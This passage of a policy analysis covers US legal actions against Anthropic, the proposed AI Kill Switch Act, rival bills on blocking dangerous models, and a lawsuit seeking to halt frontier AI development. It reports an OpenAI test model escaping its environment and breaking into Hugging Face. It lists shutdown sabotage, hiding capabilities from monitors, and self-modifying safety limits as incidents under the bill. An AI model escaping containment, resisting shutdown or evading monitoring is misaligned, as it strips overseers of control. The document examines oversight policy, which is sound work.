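Lin and the majority also disagreed about notice. Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation, because the government had shown no urgency. The majority held that the Pentagon could act first. The Pentagon sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, 15 days after the company learned of the designation, and Hegseth refused to reconsider on 3 June. The majority reasoned that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, since Anthropic's objections had failed then. The 2008 Kadi judgment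 similarly allowed the EU to act first and explain afterwards. But Kadi could challenge the EU's reasons before a judge who would check the facts, whereas Anthropic's first appeal was to Hegseth, who had already announced that "This decision is final."

### The request for a rehearing

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in the 2010 law. The government was expected to appeal her ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

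On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear its case, with all the court's judges if necessary. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation remains in force.

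### What Anthropic lost while it waited

Lin temporarily blocked the government-wide ban and the designation under the 2010 law on 26 March, 27 days after Trump's announcement. By then more than 100 business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about dealing with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for non-defence work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026.

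The other designation has been in force for nine months. The appeals court refused to suspend it in April, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The judges called this a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. In early March the Pentagon had given its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The appeals court ruled about three weeks after that period ended, so even a victory for Anthropic would have come too late to prevent much of the removal.

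The government cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as evidence that the company had not suffered. Lin gave this little weight because she had already blocked the broader measures. Still, the growth suggests that the remaining designation did limited damage to a company with so many other customers. A start-up that sold mainly to the military might not have survived the nearly seven months it took to get a ruling.

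## The AI Kill Switch Act and rival US proposals

The Commerce and Defense departments both acted against Anthropic under laws Congress wrote to address other threats. Members of Congress have since proposed laws specifically for stopping AI models. The narrowest is the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a large developer to slow, restrict or shut down a model after a serious incident. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI it was testing had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

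### Which companies the bill covers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company that meets three conditions. The company must operate an AI system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, at the prevailing price of cloud computing. It must offer that system to others through a hosted service or something similar. It must also have earned, together with its affiliates, at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The Act would exempt companies that provide AI only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

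The $100 million threshold is higher than it may look. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million hours. At 40 per cent of the chip's top speed, that is enough for

5 × 10^7 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 7 × 10^25 operations

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so some could fall below the threshold. That would depend largely on whether officials counted only the final training run or also the experiments before it. If cloud prices halved, a model would need twice as much computing to qualify.

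Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would have to update the definitions of covered companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law, and every year after that. These updates would let CISA correct an outdated threshold, but they would also let officials change which companies are covered to suit themselves. For example, a revenue threshold set just below the largest developer's revenue would cover only that developer.

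### What counts as an incident

The Secretary could act after any of four kinds of incident:

1. A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. A model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
3. A model hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
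4. A model escapes control by pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Examples include changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

Only the second kind requires harm. A model caught copying itself to outside servers would qualify under the fourth before it had hurt anyone. This is sensible, because waiting for damage could make the model impossible to contain.

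But the fourth kind of incident is also very broad. If a developer's models carried out 50 million tasks a day and pursued an unintended goal in one in a million, the developer would have 50 possible incidents a day. Every developer of that size would have a similar number, so the Secretary could choose which company to act against, much as Justice Jackson feared. A court might read the definition more narrowly because several of the bill's examples are serious. Any order would also have to be proportionate to the incident.

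Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. That deadline is useful for studying failures but much too slow for stopping a model that is spreading, so the government would need another way to find out.

### From throttling to shutdown

Every covered company would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the model down completely. CISA would also have to consider requiring graduated responses when there is credible evidence that an incident could happen. The company might first slow the model or reduce its computing power, then disable one of its capabilities, then suspend the model, and finally shut it down. It could also move customers to a backup or an earlier version.

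A shutdown would disrupt businesses less if they had a backup model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that businesses could suddenly lose a model they rely on, and suggests that they keep a second one ready. A backup from another developer would be safer than an earlier version of the same model, which may have the same fault. CISA would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

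The emergency power to give orders is narrower than the graduated system. The Secretary would first have to determine that an incident "has occurred", after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, neither of whom could veto the decision. The Secretary could then order "the covered entity at issue" to take proportionate action. Evidence of a coming disaster would not be enough unless the warning signs were themselves an incident, such as a model hiding its capabilities. If a model complied with a customer's request for help designing a biological weapon, the Secretary might have no power to act until people had died.

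The account-level power is the easiest to misuse against a critic. An order could require the developer to suspend any account the Secretary had identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the developer's terms of service. A campaign group that lost its account this way could not appeal under the bill, because only the developer can. The proportionality requirement should prevent the suspension if the account had nothing to do with the incident, but the developer would have to be willing to argue this on its customer's behalf.

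A company that broke the act's general requirements would face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. A $20 million daily penalty would quickly ruin a company with revenue of $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day. For a company with revenue of $50 billion a year, it would be about 15 per cent of daily revenue, and the company might decide to keep the model running and pay. The Attorney General could also ask a court to enforce the order.

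The bill does not treat a "technical defect" as a violation if the company fixes it within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this would excuse a company whose off switch failed during an emergency.

### How a company could appeal

A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, which would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and if the Secretary didn't respond, the request would be refused. The process would therefore take at most seven days from the order, and a request could be refused without anyone having read it.

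The company could also ask the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to review the order if it filed within 60 days, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. The same court took until late September to rule on the Pentagon's March designation of Anthropic. The order would have no expiry date, so a mistaken shutdown could last for months. The bill doesn't provide for an independent reviewer like the UN Ombudsperson.

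The bill improves on the June export order in some ways. The company would have to tell users about any order under the bill as far as practicable, and the Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident, the actions ordered and the reasons for them. But the bill sets no deadline for that report, and non-public information that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws. The bill also leaves export law unchanged, so an administration that found the new procedure inconvenient could send another is-informed letter instead.

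### Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in?

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents" (the break-in and the hacking abilities that led to the June order), but the bill may not cover either one.

The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI said the break-in happened "during an internal evaluation" of how well its models could hack, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*. Read literally, the exclusion would have prevented the Secretary from issuing an order. The government could argue that the test ended when the AI left its controlled environment and attacked another company. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports this argument,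 because it covers only tests in a controlled environment. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could argue that the attack was still part of a test.

The exclusion is useful because developers test models by trying to make them misbehave, and they would test less thoroughly if every bad result could lead to a shutdown. Congress could keep that protection but end the exclusion as soon as a model affects systems outside the test. CISA could not make this change itself, because the bill lets it redefine which companies and systems are covered, but not which incidents. The drafting stamp on the copy Lieu published is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, which may explain why the bill fits that case poorly.

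The June case fits no better, because Fable 5 was doing what its users asked and nobody had reported any deaths or large losses. The government might have argued that helping with an attack was a goal Anthropic did not intend, but Anthropic could have replied that Amazon's researchers had found the jailbreak through testing.

### Military, internal and open-weight models

The bill would almost certainly not cover a model that the Pentagon built for its own use, because the model would earn no revenue and have no outside customers. Vitalik Buterin was worried about this kind of exemption.

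The bill could cover a commercial model that a developer supplied to the Pentagon, and the developer would then have to be able to shut the model down. But in the supply-chain case, the appeals court held that a developer's control over its model could justify a designation. A supplier might therefore risk losing its military business under another law for having the off switch that the bill requires. Congress could avoid this by giving the Pentagon the switch for military copies, but then the Pentagon would decide whether to stop its own AI.

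This law would only partly cover internal models. An order could probably cover an unreleased OpenAI model, such as one of those involved in the break-in, because OpenAI already sells access to large models. But a laboratory that kept all its models to itself would be exempt, however powerful they were. The government would have no way to intervene under this law if that laboratory's models started improving themselves in secret.

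The bill also has little effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that only publishes weights might not count as offering a hosted service, while a cloud company that earns enough from running the same model for customers could be covered. Either way, an order could not stop copies on private computers. CISA could try to extend the definition to open-weight developers, since it must consider how companies make weights available. But developers can't shut down copies they don't control, so the requirement would effectively ban them from publishing such models. Lieu himself is concerned with closed models, and argues in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) that "advanced closed-weight models" are already hacking other companies.

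### When several developers share a flaw

The bill's emergency power is targeted. If a training method used across the industry made one company's model resist shutdown, the Secretary could act against that company. Other companies' models might have the same flaw, but those companies would not be "at issue" until their own models were involved in an incident. If three companies each had an incident, the Secretary could presumably issue three orders, or order only one of them to act.

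The graduated system could help, because CISA could require every covered company to be ready to restrict a model when there was credible evidence of danger. But the requirement would cover only readiness, and the Secretary could still order a restriction only after an incident. If several models share a danger, the bill relies on the other developers to act voluntarily while their offline competitor's customers look for a replacement.

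### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's draft bill

On 10 June, two days before the export order, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground unsafe aircraft. The power would cover only four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the others worse. An outside body would first test each model, and the law would need protections "against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

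A companion page, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes covering models trained with more than 10^25 operations if their developer earns more than $500 million from AI or spends more than $1 billion on AI research and development. The spending test would cover the secretive laboratory that the Kill Switch Act misses. Anthropic also wanted to base penalties on a company's worldwide revenue, so that the largest developers could not simply pay them. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its dominance.

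By October the main complaint was that Anthropic's proposals were too weak. Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been showing lawmakers. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Independent evaluators would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

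To block the model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the court would have to consider how a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

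This would be strong protection against abuse. In the June case, officials would have had to show a judge that Fable 5 created an imminent risk on that scale, and they would probably have lost, even if they were right about the danger. Unlike the Kill Switch Act, the draft would let the government act on a risk before an incident occurred, which is one advantage for safety.

Hashim thinks the draft puts Anthropic's business interests ahead of safety. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audits. The draft would also override some state laws and stop state courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks. In June, Anthropic had argued that Congress should override state law only if the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. Anthropic called the draft "sensible policies" based on that framework, but its head of federal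 affairs later admitted that the wording on state law was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

Hashim sees Anthropic's draft as the work of a company that a "capricious executive branch" has targeted. Anthropic has good reason to fear such treatment, so its draft isn't necessarily an attempt at capture. But a rule that protects a company from vindictive officials also protects it from honest ones, and a company writing its own rules has little incentive to find the right balance. Neither the draft nor the Kill Switch Act takes the middle course of letting officials act immediately but requiring a judge's approval within days.

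### Three bills for the Commerce Department

Three other bills would create a regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them.

The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, describes a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors also promise due process. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months.

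Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Officials must decide to stop a model under the other proposals, but under MONITOR they could keep one off the market by not approving it. That protects the public when the evidence is unclear, but it also makes it easier for officials to delay a company they disfavour without explanation.

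The FRONTIER Act began as a bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Obernolte's office announced it in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), on the same day as the Kill Switch Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, noted that the July version would have overridden new state laws on matters such as audits and incident reports. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. The revised version has no binding federal safety standards, so officials would have no fixed test for deciding which models to block.

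| Proposal | Who could block a model | On what grounds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident has already occurred | In committee in the House |
| SAFE AI Act | Secretary of Commerce | The model seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department regulator | The model lacks approval | Introduced in the Senate |
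| Revised FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department | The model is dangerous, with no binding standard | Proposed, without Obernolte |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | Not introduced |

Unless a law sets a special procedure, an American company can usually challenge an agency's decision in court only after it is final. The judge normally asks whether the decision was reasonable, not whether it was correct. Congress would therefore need to write any faster or stricter review into these bills. The need is particularly strong because the department that would hold the power also issued the June order.

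The bills also differ in who would provide the evidence. MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent organisations to check models, while SAFE relies mainly on government staff. Private evaluators may go easy on developers to win business, but they are harder for a president to direct. Government evaluators have less reason to please the companies, though they have more reason to please the administration. Using both would make it harder for developers or the administration to control the findings, but it would slow approvals.

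SAFE is the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast AI advances. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", and to keep a given level of human oversight. The center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The limits could work as a uniform measure if they were the same for every developer. If each developer proposed its own, officials could accept a generous limit from one company and demand a stricter one from its competitor.

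None of these proposals is close to becoming law. The Kill Switch Act had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, but no recorded votes, according to PRIA's *AI Kill Switch Act*. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Bills that have not passed lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Democrats, who lead most of these bills, will then control Congress. That may help, but they would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

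### A lawsuit against five companies

The consumer-advocacy group Public Citizen and other nonprofits are trying to stop several developers at once without waiting for Congress. On 12 November they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites statements by the companies' own leaders about the danger to humanity.

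If the nonprofits won, none of the five companies could use the halt to overtake another. No politician would have chosen the targets, and the companies could defend themselves before a final ruling. But the plaintiffs chose whom to sue, and an order against those five would leave other American and foreign developers free to continue. A defendant could also settle separately by promising new safeguards and keep working while the others stopped.

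Jackson's argument suggests that a judge would want very strong evidence before halting so much of an industry. The leaders' warnings are some evidence that the danger is serious, but most of those leaders also argue that they can manage it. The court would have to decide whether continuing is an unfair business practice, and then which research counts as "frontier" development and when it could resume. Courts are less suited to those technical decisions than a specialist regulator. The case is only three weeks old, so any lasting order is probably a long way off.
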